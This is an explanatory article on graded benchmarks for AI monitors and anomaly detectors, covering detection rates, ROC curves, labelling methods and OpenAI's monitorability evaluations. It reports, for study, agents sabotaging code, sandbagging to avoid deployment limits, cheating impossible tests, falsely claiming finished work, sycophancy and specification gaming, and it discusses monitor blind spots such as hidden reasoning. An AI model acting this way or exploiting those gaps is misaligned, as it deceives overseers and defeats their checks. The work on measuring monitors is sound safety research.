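# Graded benchmarks for AI monitors and anomaly detectors

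## What a graded benchmark measures

A graded benchmark is a test for systems that raise alarms. A tester collects items, such as transcripts or stretches of a measurement series. Some items contain a signal, which is the property the system has to find, such as sabotage in a transcript or a fault in a temperature reading. Items without a signal are benign. The tester sorts the items that contain a signal into grades, from cases that almost any system would catch to cases that almost none would. The benchmark gives a figure for each grade, whereas an ordinary benchmark gives one figure for the whole collection. The results show how weak a signal the system can still catch and how many false alarms it raises.

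Graded benchmarks test two kinds of system. Monitors read the inputs, reasoning or actions of another AI system and flag misbehaviour or misuse. Anomaly detectors search data for points that do not belong with the rest. "Detector" is the general word for both.

### From a score to an alarm

AI companies increasingly use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, for internal work that includes safety research and training new models. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how the companies monitor these agents. A separate model, the monitor, reads the transcript of what an agent did and flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is a real concern and decide how to respond. GovAI calls this offline monitoring because it happens after the agent has acted.

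Spacecraft engineers have a similar problem with numbers instead of text. A spacecraft sends back thousands of channels of telemetry (temperatures, power levels, instrument states), and the usual alarm goes off when a reading leaves a fixed range. This misses readings that are within range but abnormal for that moment. *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector for such readings, built at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and tested on data from the SMAP satellite and the Mars rover Curiosity. For each channel, a small neural network trained on normal operation predicts the next value from the channel's recent values and the commands going to and from the craft. The error is the absolute difference between the prediction and the reading. The detector smooths this error over time because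 sudden but normal changes also produce brief spikes. A large smoothed error means that the channel is departing from the patterns in its own history.

In both settings the detector's output can be a score, and someone has to choose an alarm threshold, the score at or above which the detector raises an alarm. Hundman and colleagues set theirs at the mean of the recent smoothed errors plus *z* standard deviations. Their procedure tries several values of *z* and keeps the one for which removing everything above the threshold would most reduce the mean and spread of the remaining errors, with a penalty for flagging many values or many separate stretches. Values of *z* between two and ten worked well, and values under two generally gave too many false alarms. A monitor that answers only "suspicious" or "not suspicious" also has a threshold, but it is implicit in the model and the wording of the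 prompt, so it is harder to see and adjust.

### The basic rates

Every item ends in one of four ways:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Signal present | hit | miss |
| Benign | false alarm | correct rejection |

The detection rate is the share of items with the signal that the detector flags, and the miss rate is one minus the detection rate. The false alarm rate is the share of benign items that the detector flags. The base rate is the share of all items that contain the signal, and it can differ widely between a test set and real use. For example, if a test set has 300 items with the signal and 1,000 benign items, its base rate is 23%. A detector that flags 210 of the items with the signal and 50 of the benign items has a detection rate of 70%, a miss rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

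The false alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a study of agents that claim to have finished a task when they have not, a detector flagged 10% of the agents' runs, and half of those flags were wrong. False alarms therefore made up 5% of all runs, which sounds much better than half of all alarms, though both figures describe the same result. How the two relate depends on the base rate.

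The detection rate also depends on the stage at which detections are counted. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag transcripts that contain a staged attack, but GovAI points out that later filters can discard a flagged transcript before a human reads it. The detection rate of the whole system may therefore be lower than that of the monitors.

Misses and false alarms cause different kinds of harm. According to the review *Machine Learning for Reliability Engineering and Safety Applications* (2020), one missed fault can mean the loss of a spacecraft mission, while even a low false alarm rate can overwhelm operators with alarms when a mission sends down gigabytes or terabytes of data a day. A mild case of the second problem occurred on the Space Shuttle mission STS-115, where two NASA tools caught every anomaly that engineers had identified but also flagged many normal events, according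 to Hundman and colleagues.

Lowering the threshold can only add alarms, so neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate can fall. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a study in which researchers trained language models to admit to hidden objectives and a monitor gave each transcript a suspiciousness score. On one task, with transcripts from a model that had gone through this training, the monitor missed 95% of the cases at a threshold of 80, 91% at 50 and 73% at 20. On all the other tasks it missed every case at any threshold between 10 and 80, which the researchers attributed to having deliberately chosen subtle objectives. Such a result shows that the items were too hard for the monitor, but not by how much. Easier grades would have shown the difficulty at which the monitor begins to detect cases.

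### The ROC curve and the area under it

A user who compares two detectors at one threshold each may be comparing little more than their thresholds. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) used language models to search transcripts of AI agents for defects in the tests the agents were taking. For one type of defect, called "ground truth access", GPT-5.4 had a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 16%, while Sonnet 4.6 had rates of 42% and 5%. These rates aren't enough to determine whether GPT-5.4 is better at identifying the defect or just has a lower threshold for reporting it.

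The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's detection rate against its false alarm rate for every possible threshold. Radar engineers developed it during the Second World War, and psychologists soon adopted it for experiments on perception. Suppose a detector scores three items containing the signal at 90, 60 and 30, and four benign items at 70, 40, 20 and 10. A threshold of 80 catches one signal in three with no false alarms. A threshold of 50 catches two in three and flags one benign item in four, and a threshold of 25 catches all three and flags two benign items in four. These are three points on the same curve. Changing the threshold only changes the position on the curve, while a detector that separates signal from benign items better has a higher curve.

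The area under the curve (AUC) reduces the curve to one number. It equals the probability that a random item with the signal scores higher than a random benign item. In the small example, the item with the signal scores higher in nine of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Real monitors differ both in how readily they raise an alarm and in how well they distinguish misbehaviour from normal behaviour. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) compared many language models as monitors and found that those with lower miss rates tended to have higher false alarm rates, with a correlation of −0.54. The correlation would have been much stronger if the models had differed only in how readily they raise an alarm. Many models did worse than some other model on both rates. Instructing the models to provide evidence also sharply increased false alarms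 where misbehaviour appeared as explicit, quotable text.

The AUC covers every threshold, including those that would be unusable in practice. It also holds only for the benign items in the test. *Grading the Graders* (2026) reports on a statistical detector for prompt injection, an attack that slips instructions into the text a language model processes. The detector had an AUC of 0.82 on held-out data, but it flagged 92% of benign inputs once the inputs became as varied as in realistic use.

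### What one average hides

Consider two monitors and a benchmark with three grades of 100 items each. Both monitors have the same false alarm rate.

| Grade | Caught by monitor A | Caught by monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong signal | 95 | 72 |
| Medium signal | 75 | 70 |
| Weak signal | 40 | 68 |
| Average | 70% | 70% |

Monitors A and B have the same average score. A monitor's detection rate in use is the sum of its rates for each grade, each multiplied by that grade's share of real cases. If 10% of real cases are strong, 20% medium and 70% weak, A detects 9.5 + 15 + 28 = 52.5% of them and B detects 7.2 + 14 + 47.6 = 68.8%. If 70% are strong, 20% medium and 10% weak, A detects 85.5% and B detects 71.2%. With medium cases fixed at 20%, A detects more than B as long as weak cases make up less than about 38% of the total.

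The benchmark's 70% is itself a weighted average of this kind. Its weights are one third each because the tester chose to make 100 items per grade, and that choice has nothing to do with how often strong and weak cases occur. The AUC inherits the problem: if all grades share the same benign items, the AUC of the whole set is the average of the AUCs of the grades, weighted by the number of items in each. A user who has the rates grade by grade can put in other weights. A user who has only the average cannot recover them. (With many grades, the row of rates becomes a detection curve, the detection rate plotted against signal strength.)

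Monitor A's pattern is fairly common in practice. After its detector failed on varied inputs, *Grading the Graders* compared each response only with normal responses to the same prompt, which cut the false alarm rate to 30% and still caught every strong attack. With a further change in how the detector represented text, it caught 75% of weak attacks and 60% of attacks in which the model carried out the injected instruction but left no trace of it in its output. The 60% figure somewhat overstates the detector's ability, because flagging 30% of responses at random would also catch about 30% of the attacks.

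Scoring the faint cases separately can also reveal differences between tools. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) compared ways of finding anomalies in computer security logs, and reported separate results for 20 borderline scenarios that were less obvious than the rest. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small language model from Meta, flagged 16 of them, while Wazuh, a rule-based tool, flagged 4. Twenty scenarios is a small sample, but a gap of 12 is unlikely to be due to chance.

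The opposite mistake is to read a score on hard items as a score on all items. *M-GATE* (2026) tests whether language models can detect grammatical errors in many languages, using the hardest items that could be found for each language. Leading models score near chance on it. On ordinary errors, the same models score 0.68 to 0.94 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and GPT-5.4 scores 0.84 points higher than it does on the hard items. These models detect everyday errors quite reliably, which a reader could not tell from the headline score alone.

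### Strength and difficulty

A benchmark can grade its items by signal strength or by difficulty, which people often conflate. Signal strength is how much of the signal an item contains, on a scale the tester sets without reference to the detectors being tested. Difficulty is how likely detectors are to get the item wrong. For example, if an engineer adds two degrees to a recorded temperature, the signal strength is two degrees whichever detector is tested, but the difficulty depends on the detector. An alarm with fixed limits will always miss the change if the reading stays within its permitted range, while a detector that predicts the next value may catch it easily.

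*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) makes the same point with a puzzle about comparing total areas of circles. All instances are about equally easy for a solver that counts. A solver that samples at random can stop once the difference in area is statistically significant, so it takes longer when the areas are closer. The difference in area is a property of the picture, but it affects difficulty only for the solver that samples. Monitor B in the example above is much like the solver that counts, since its detection rate hardly changes between strong and weak signals.

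An item's difficulty depends on the detectors used, so estimating it requires a sample of detectors. In machine learning the usual measure is "instance hardness", which *Data Complexity* (2023) estimates from how often a set of different models misclassifies an item. The estimate varies with the choice of models and their training data. *A Comparative Evaluation of Curriculum Learning with Filtering and Boosting* (2013) describes the extreme case, in which every conceivable learning algorithm gets equal weight and all items come out equally hard. Items differ in hardness only when the estimate is limited to algorithms that people actually use, and a new kind of detector can change their order.

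The literature does not consistently distinguish difficulty from signal strength. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) sorts existing measures of "difficulty" into those that describe the data, such as noise or similarity to other points, and those that describe the behavior of the model under study. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*, Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015) use "point difficulty" for how closely anomalous points resemble normal ones, which is closer to the inverse of signal strength.

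### Planted and natural signals

A planted signal is one that the tester put there or caused. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors with staged attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions that a misaligned model might take. A natural signal arises without the tester causing it, and somebody finds it afterwards. The anomalies that Hundman and colleagues used were natural, since they came from reports that mission staff had filed on unexpected events in flight. A signal can be natural even in an artificial setting. The agents in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* worked in simulated customer service, but nobody told them to falsely claim success.

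There are seldom enough natural signals to build a test from. Emmott and colleagues cite estimates that only one item in 100,000 or in a million is an anomaly in many security applications, and the owners of such data often withhold them for privacy or security reasons. Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) note in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* that spacecraft operators rarely have the labelled past anomalies that detection methods typically require. Some cases in the data also go unnoticed. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. A collection of natural signals may therefore lack the grades on which monitors A and B differ most, whereas a tester who plants the weak cases knows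 where they are.

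## How the tester defines the signal

When a tester plants a signal, what they know about each item may differ slightly from what the benchmark claims to test. Suppose a tester instructs a model to sabotage a program and labels every resulting transcript as sabotage. In some runs the model will ignore the instruction, and the benchmark will count a miss when a monitor correctly raises no alarm.

Testers establish that a signal is present by editing an item, instructing a model to misbehave, changing a model's input and observing the effect, checking the outcome with a program, or asking raters for a judgement. Each method lets the tester be sure of different things, so the meaning of a miss or a false alarm depends on the method.

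### Edited items and instructed models

Editing gives the tester the most control. An engineer who adds two degrees to a recorded temperature knows which reading is false and by how much. The nearest equivalent for text is a pair of versions, one with a particular flaw and one without it. *AutoMonitor-Bench* takes some of its items from an existing dataset in which every programming task has a secure and an insecure solution. The tester can be confident that the insecure version contains a particular flaw. But the secure version may contain a different, unintended flaw, and a monitor that reports it will be wrongly scored as raising a false alarm.

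With AI agents it is often easier to have a model produce the misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues describe 13 evaluations they built or adapted at OpenAI, some of which work this way. The evaluations test monitorability, the paper's term for how well a monitor can predict a chosen property of an agent's behaviour from what the agent writes, including its chain of thought (the reasoning a model puts into words before it answers or acts). Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the agent, since an honest chain of thought in French is no use to a monitor that can't read French.

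In one of these evaluations, an agent receives a snapshot of OpenAI's codebase, a realistic task and a malicious side task. The monitor does not see the side-task instruction and has to look for credible signs of sabotage. The agent may not follow that instruction, so a judge model that knows the side task decides whether the agent seriously attempted it. Guan and colleagues call this an outcome-property evaluation because the label describes something the agent did or produced.

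The labels still caused trouble. In this evaluation and in SHADE-Arena, an existing benchmark with a similar design, monitors often raised an alarm when an agent tried the side task and failed. The labels treated these runs as benign, so the alarms counted as false. The researchers filtered out some of the cases as a short-term fix. The dispute is really about whether sabotage means the attempt or the success, and anyone running a monitor would presumably want to hear about both. (Whether models that sabotage on instruction resemble models that do so unprompted is a separate problem.)

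### Outcomes that a program can check

A program can sometimes replace the judge. Guan and colleagues gave models coding tasks with requirements that should be impossible to meet, such as a limit on running time or solution length. If a solution passes all the tests, the model must have cheated. Another task, adapted from an OpenAI interview question, requires an impossibly high score from a classifier, which encourages the model to train it on the test data. Each task also has a variant that explicitly tells the model not to cheat.

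The program checks only whether the tests passed. The tester treats a pass as cheating because they believe no honest solution exists, which is hard to prove. For example, no general method exists for showing that a given program is the shortest possible. If a capable model finds an honest solution that the tester thought impossible, the tester will label it as cheating and count a miss against a monitor that correctly finds nothing wrong. These labels can therefore become less reliable as models improve.

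In another group of tasks, called Flaky-tools, the researchers made the work impossible, for example by removing the image from questions about a chart or making every tool fail. An honest agent reports the problem. A judge model applies the label "misbehaviour" if the agent claims to have finished or hides that it couldn't. The researchers use a model for this because no program can make that decision.

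Guan and colleagues found misses that were clearly the monitor's errors in only one outcome-property evaluation, Flaky-tools. In the others, the misses they examined all seemed to come from wrong labels, often because the definition of misbehaviour was ambiguous. When all the remaining misses come from wrong labels, a benchmark can't show further improvement in the detection rate, because a better monitor would still disagree with those labels. A plausible explanation for the misses in Flaky-tools is that an agent can falsely claim to have done a job without elaborate reasoning, so its chain of thought may contain no trace of the lie.

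### Steps that the agent must have taken

A tester can also infer from a correct answer how the agent reached it. Guan and colleagues collected mathematics and physics problems that have few known solutions and answers that are hard to guess. Human experts listed every valid solution as a set of theorems, and other experts reviewed the lists. One problem is to find a muon's speed from its average lifetime and the distance it travels before it decays. The experts found three solutions, which use the invariance of the spacetime interval, the Lorentz factor, or time dilation combined with hyperbolic identities. An agent that answers correctly almost certainly used one of the three, and the monitor succeeds if it finds at least one complete solution in the agent's reasoning. Guan and colleagues call this a process evaluation.

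The label is wrong if the model found a route that the experts missed, which becomes more likely as models get better at mathematics. A process evaluation also has no benign items. A model with a wrong answer may have applied the right theorem and then made an arithmetic mistake, so the tester can't say that the theorem is absent. The tester can therefore measure only the detection rate, and a monitor could get a perfect one by claiming to find a valid route every time. The researchers wrote some negative examples by hand to check that their monitors didn't do this.

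### Causes and their effects

Some signals concern the reason for a behaviour. For example, a tester may want to know whether a monitor can tell that a hint influenced a model's answer. In an intervention evaluation, the tester runs the same question many times with the hint and many times without it. If the model gives the hinted answer more often with the hint, the hint must have caused some of those answers.

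The difficulty is that nobody can say which ones. Guan and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice question that has four options. Without the hint, the model guesses and picks the hinted option 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint in 80% of runs and guesses in the other 20%, so it picks the hinted option in 80% + 5% = 85% of runs. The tester sees only the 25% and the 85%. The difference, 60 percentage points, is the total effect of the hint. Dividing it by 85% gives the smallest share of the hinted answers that the hint must account for:

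R = (85% − 25%) / 85% = 12/17, or about 71%

The true share in this example is 80/85, or about 94%, but the tester cannot know this. Guan and colleagues therefore ask only that the monitor flag at least 71% of the hinted answers given in runs with the hint. Their adjusted detection rate is the share of these answers that the monitor flags, divided by R and capped at 1. A monitor that flags 60% of them gets 0.60 / 0.71 = 0.85, and one that flags 71% or more gets 1. The calculation assumes that the hint never makes the hinted answer less likely overall.

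MonitorBench, a benchmark that Wang and a larger team published in 2026, uses the same capped ratio as its whole score. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) restate the definition and apply it to tasks in which the hint is the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In these tasks, a "success" is a correct answer, and R is the share of successes that the tester can attribute to the guess. They calculate the score for each question and average it over the questions where the guess raised the success rate.

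The correction is fair to the monitor but also generous. In the example above, the monitor could miss a quarter of the answers that really followed the hint and still score 1. The ratio also doesn't depend on which answers the monitor flags, so the monitor could score 1 by flagging the right number of answers that didn't follow the hint.

A model may also ignore a planted hint, leaving no influence for the monitor to find. Both benchmarks leave out questions where the measured effect is zero or negative, but chance can make an ineffective hint look effective. Suppose a model picks the hinted option in 6 of 30 runs without the hint and in 8 of 30 runs with it, and the difference is due to chance. R is then 2/8, or 25%. A monitor that correctly reports no influence flags none of the eight answers and scores zero.

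This problem affected OpenAI's own results. One evaluation tested for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly, by telling the model that showing advanced knowledge would prevent its deployment. During one large training run, monitorability on this evaluation seemed to fall. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced the fall to chance. Later in training the model had largely stopped sandbagging, and many of its remaining wrong answers weren't the ones suggested in the prompt, so the score had come to depend on questions where the model had simply made a mistake.

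OpenAI now randomly splits the 30 runs in each condition into groups of 18 and 12. A question counts only if the larger group shows an effect of more than 1.96 standard errors. OpenAI then calculates the score from the smaller group, because using the same runs for both steps would favour questions where luck had exaggerated the effect. Fewer than 10% of the sandbagging questions qualified under this rule from about step 600 of the training run, so OpenAI no longer reports a score for that stage.

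Small samples make the problem worse. Wang and colleagues ran each test instance four times. With four runs in each condition, a hint that has no effect will appear to help 36% of the time on a question the model gets right half the time. Their main comparison is stricter because it includes only questions that showed a positive effect in all three versions of the model they studied.

### One score for three kinds of label

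Guan and colleagues wanted a score that would allow fair comparisons between models that misbehave at different rates. Common scores don't allow this. F1, for instance, combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, and that share depends on how common the signal is. A monitor with a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1% has an F1 of 0.99 if half the items contain the signal, but 0.66 if 1% of them do. A monitor that flags everything has an F1 of 0.95 if 90% of items contain the signal.

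The paper's alternative is g-mean squared, the detection rate multiplied by the true negative rate (the share of benign items that the monitor does not flag). The monitor with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate scores 0.98 at any base rate, and the monitor that flags everything scores zero. A monitor that flags half the items at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the paper's figure for a random monitor.

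The formula has to change with the kind of label. Process evaluations have no benign items, so the researchers set the true negative rate to 1. In intervention evaluations, they replace the detection rate with the capped ratio. They also take the geometric mean of two true negative rates, one for runs without the hint and one for runs in which the model saw the hint but didn't give the hinted answer. Runs without the hint are usually easier to recognise as benign, so a pooled rate could be high even if the monitor failed on all the others.

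These changes also shift the score a useless monitor would get. The table applies each formula to two such monitors, using the four-option question for the rows that involve a hint.

| Score | Flags half at random | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|
| g-mean squared, outcome-property | 0.25 | 0 |
| g-mean squared, process | 0.50 | 1 |
| g-mean squared, intervention | 0.35 | 0 |
| MonitorBench score | 0.71 | 1 |

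A score of 0.5 is well above chance in an outcome-property evaluation but at chance in a process evaluation. The MonitorBench score has no penalty for false alarms, so it is hard to interpret without a separate check on them.

Even in its basic form, g-mean squared can rank monitors in an order that users would reject. A monitor that catches 20% of sabotage and never raises a false alarm scores 0.20, while a coin flip scores 0.25, yet most companies would much rather have the monitor. Guan and colleagues note that researchers in this area commonly set the alarm threshold to give a fixed false alarm rate on ordinary traffic and then report the detection rate. They did not do this, and they expect their monitors to raise fewer false alarms in ordinary use than in the tests.

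### What OpenAI found

The monitor in most of the experiments was GPT-5 Thinking. The agents included several OpenAI models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. Most were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and longer chains of thought generally gave higher scores. A monitor given only the chain of thought did much better than one given only the actions and final answers. A monitor given everything usually did best, although text in an agent's final response misled it in a few cases in training.

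OpenAI's models tended to score higher than the others. All the monitors were also OpenAI models, and the paper acknowledges that they may read reasoning in a familiar style more easily.

Several findings suggest ways to make monitoring easier. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model's abilities and be easier to monitor, though it uses more compute. When a weak monitor watches a strong agent, giving the monitor more time to reason helps, especially if it can read the agent's chain of thought. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the agent's reasoning about them also raised scores on many of the evaluations.

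The researchers also examined two large runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Monitorability rose at the start of both runs and then stayed fairly steady, apart from a considerable dip in the middle of one, although many people expect reinforcement learning to make chains of thought less readable. Those results are for models from 2025. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI has since reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

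To test whether the evaluations would detect a real decline, Guan and colleagues caused one. They rewarded a model when its later actions were hard to predict from its written reasoning. Its chains of thought became much shorter, some shrank to single filler words such as "Weasel", and its overall score dropped sharply. They penalized a different model only for mentioning three specific topics, including cheating on tests. Its score fell slightly in the impossible coding tasks and hardly changed in the other 12 evaluations, so the suite would have missed the change without the coding tasks.

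Engels, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) adapted the suite in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* for a model that drafts a whole block of text and revises it repeatedly. They found the model about as monitorable as a similar one that writes one word at a time.

### The choice of property

Many of these evaluations don't involve misbehaviour. In one, researchers remove a section of a patient's records, such as the laboratory results, and then restore it. A model is supposed to use laboratory results, but the monitor still has to detect whether the restored section influenced the model's diagnosis. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails* asks monitors to predict, among other things, when a model will stop reasoning.

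Guan and colleagues include neutral properties because, as models become better behaved, their misbehaviour may become too rare for anyone to measure how well monitors catch it, while models will keep using theorems and laboratory results. The researchers hope that scores on neutral properties will still be informative about misbehaviour, and they report correlations among current models that partly support this.

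The hope depends on models being about as open about one subject as about another. But an agent may have a motive to hide sabotage that it doesn't have for the Lorentz factor, and the model with the penalty on three topics shows that reasoning can become less open about one subject while staying open about the rest. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) makes a similar point about the whole suite, which is that a monitor that can identify a hint or a theorem may not be able to detect information that an agent strategically leaves out or makes up.

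The choice of property also largely determines how high the scores are. Van Deventer and colleagues ran six of the evaluations on twelve models. Scores were bunched near the maximum on the physics problems and on a test of whether a user's stored personal details had influenced the model's advice. They were bunched near the minimum on a test of whether a user's opinion had swayed the model's moral judgement. None of these three evaluations can separate the twelve models well, and an average over the suite would depend heavily on how many evaluations of each kind the tester included.

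Even a precisely worded property can be ambiguous. Wang and colleagues studied looped language models, which pass their internal state through the same layers several times for each word they produce. On logic puzzles where the prompt gave the answer as the user's guess and told the model to conceal that it used the guess, one small model's MonitorBench score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% when the number of loops rose from four to eight. In the transcripts the researchers read, the model with four loops tended to work openly towards the user's guess. With more loops, it more often solved the puzzle and used the guess as a check, or didn't mention it at all.

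If the model relies on a guess but leaves it out, the monitor loses information it needs. If the model only checks its own answer against the guess, a monitor that reports no reliance may be right, because its task is to flag answers that the model derived from the guess. But the check can still raise the success rate, and the formula then treats the guess as an influence that the monitor should have flagged. The drop in the score probably reflects both cases, and the score alone isn't enough to determine their proportions.

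### Raters and AutoMonitor-Bench

When no program or experiment can determine the correct label, testers use human raters. Raters can apply ideas such as "harmful" or "dishonest" directly, but they disagree with each other and make mistakes, as older archives of labelled anomalies show. AutoMonitor-Bench uses raters for some of its labels, and it is useful for comparing labelling methods because it labels each of its three categories differently. It contains 1,505 pairs of responses, each with one misbehaving and one benign response to the same task, and the monitor judges every response separately. AutoMonitor-Bench describes the categories as increasingly implicit.

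**Safety and permission violations** (586 pairs) include the secure and insecure programs. The rest are answers to harmful requests, taken from a public dataset in which people compared two responses and chose the better one. The benchmark uses these choices to label one response benign and the other misbehaviour, even though both may be harmful or both acceptable.

**Sycophancy and bias** (481 pairs) covers cases where a model gives in to a suggestion. The testers took questions with known answers and added a cue favouring a wrong answer, such as a user saying they are certain that the answer is D. They kept a question only if the same model answered correctly without the cue and gave the suggested wrong answer with it.

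The filter works on single responses, so it can't rule out chance the way repeated runs can. The testers allowed up to five attempts per question. If a model unaffected by the cue would pick the suggested answer 10% of the time, it will do so at least once in five attempts 41% of the time. The filter also creates a shortcut, because every misbehaving response ends in a wrong answer and every benign one in a right answer. A monitor that can solve the problem could therefore sort them perfectly without looking for any sign that the cue influenced the response.

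**Specification gaming** (438 pairs) means exploiting a loophole to appear successful without doing what the task intended. The testers added temptations to existing tasks, such as a bonus for finishing today or a note that an automatic reviewer reads the author's comments. Two PhD students with training in psychology and data science then reviewed the responses. A response counts as gaming only if both agreed that the model had pursued apparent success at the expense of the real goal. This rule guards against confusing gaming with incompetence, but it also removes the doubtful cases, which a monitor is most likely to get wrong in use. Each response has a single label, so the benchmark can't test whether a monitor finds where the harm begins.

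The testers ran 22 models as monitors, 12 proprietary and 10 open. Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%, and the open models generally missed more. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash had some of the lowest miss rates, while GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast had the best balance between misses and false alarms.

If more implicit misbehaviour were harder to detect, results would get worse from one category to the next. The paper gives detailed figures for four of the monitors. Each cell in the table shows the miss rate, the false alarm rate and, in brackets, the g-mean squared calculated from them.

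| Monitor | Safety and permission | Sycophancy and bias | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49%, 29% (0.36) | 29%, 25% (0.53) | 18%, 50% (0.41) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1%, 47% (0.52) | 33%, 21% (0.53) | 10%, 65% (0.32) |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6%, 40% (0.56) | 24%, 18% (0.62) | 21%, 55% (0.36) |
| Qwen3-14B | 14%, 52% (0.41) | 49%, 14% (0.44) | 38%, 47% (0.33) |

By miss rate, sycophancy is the hardest category for three of the four monitors, and GPT-4o-mini completely reverses the expected order. When false alarms are also counted, sycophancy is the easiest category for all four, though only barely for DeepSeek-V3, and specification gaming is the hardest for three. The monitors missed a lot of sycophancy mainly because they seldom raised an alarm in that category. The three categories therefore don't work as grades of difficulty. They differ in subject matter and in how the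 testers made the labels, and either could affect the results as much as how implicit the misbehaviour is.

The testers also asked whether a monitor can learn to detect unfamiliar misbehaviour from examples that are easy to produce. They assembled 153,581 training samples that shared no responses with the benchmark and used them to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. Training on insecure code alone cut its miss rate on insecure code from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms, but the resulting model missed 86% of specification gaming in code. After training on all the data, which included no specification gaming, the model missed 70% of specification gaming, up from 49% before training.

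Some of this is a change in how readily the model raises an alarm. The testers repeated the experiment with the larger Qwen3-8B. After training on insecure code, its detection rate on the specification gaming tasks that involve code fell from 57% to 10%, and the share of benign items it flagged fell from 47% to 1%. Because it flagged fewer items of both kinds, the extra misses don't show that it had become worse at telling gaming from benign responses.

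The larger model showed one clear gain outside its training category. After training on sycophancy in question answering, it caught 88% of specification gaming in question answering, up from 63%, while false alarms rose from 13% to 21%. On specification gaming in code, the same training produced false alarms on 79% of benign items. Transfer seems to have depended on the format of the task as well as the kind of misbehaviour.

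## Setting signal strength and reading the detection curve

The categories of AutoMonitor-Bench differ in too many ways to work as grades. A tester who plants the signal can avoid this problem by keeping the kind of item fixed and varying only how much of the signal it contains. With enough different amounts, the tester can plot how the detection rate rises with signal strength.

### What a dial needs

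The simplest way to set signal strength is to vary the size of a deviation, such as the number of degrees an engineer adds to a recorded temperature. A tester can also vary the share of the item they alter, for example ten minutes or ten hours of a day's readings. Another option is to keep the signal fixed and dilute it, by placing one act of sabotage among 20 or 500 harmless actions. When the signal is damage to something that should be intact, such as a readable chain of thought, the tester varies how badly they corrupt a good original.

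A graded benchmark needs a zero setting, where the signal is absent but the tester does everything else the same way. If a language model rewrites transcripts to insert sabotage, it should also rewrite the zero-strength transcripts without inserting any. Otherwise a detector can score well just by recognising the rewriting.

The order of the settings also has to hold across items. A deviation of two degrees is large in a channel that normally varies by a tenth of a degree, but hard to detect in one that varies by five. A tester who uses both channels should divide each deviation by the channel's normal variation. Weber's law is a similar rule in perception, where the smallest difference people notice between two quantities is roughly proportional to their size. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) therefore grades 88 items about magnitudes by ratio. Claude Opus 4.6 got all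 of them right and Gemini 3 Flash got 98.9%, so finding where these models begin to fail would require ratios closer to one.

Finally, the dial should change nothing except signal strength. This is hardest to ensure with dilution, because adding harmless actions also makes the transcript longer. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, independently of the others. It will raise a false alarm on 2% of benign transcripts with 20 actions and 39% of those with 500. If it also flags 39% of the 500-action transcripts that contain sabotage, it may not be detecting the sabotage at all. The tester can include benign transcripts of every length for comparison, or keep the length constant and vary the number of harmful actions.

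### Corrupted chains of thought

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, used corruption to test a rater built at Google DeepMind. The rater is a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to give a chain of thought two scores from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether a person could follow the chain of thought, and coverage measures whether it contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer. A low score is a warning that the monitored model's reasoning has become hard to monitor.

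The researchers started with one chemistry problem and a chain of thought that deserved full marks. They made it less legible by hand, using increasingly flowery language, then nonsense and finally random characters. They made it less complete by deleting more and more of the derivation. The rater's scores eventually matched the scores the researchers expected, but this is weak evidence that the rater is accurate because they had used these same cases to improve its prompt.

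For a larger test, they took chains of thought that had led to correct answers on very hard exam questions. To reduce legibility, they encoded the text or had Gemini rewrite it, for example in a fictional language or by changing languages every few words. To reduce coverage, they deleted random paragraphs, a step that a model had identified as important, or the whole text. The originals scored close to the maximum, while the garbled versions scored between 0% and 50% of the maximum on legibility. Deletions lowered coverage but often left legibility high, which suggests that the rater can distinguish the two problems.

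Only some of these changes can be graded by strength. An encoded text and a text in a fictional language have no common unit of corruption, so nobody can say in advance which is more corrupted. Emmons and colleagues therefore checked only that scores moved in the right direction, and by a lot when the damage was severe. The share of paragraphs deleted does have a unit and a true zero, but deleting equal shares can do unequal damage, because one paragraph may hold the decisive step and the next may repeat an earlier remark. Deletion also shortens the text, so a rater that simply gave longer answers higher scores would pass this part of the test.

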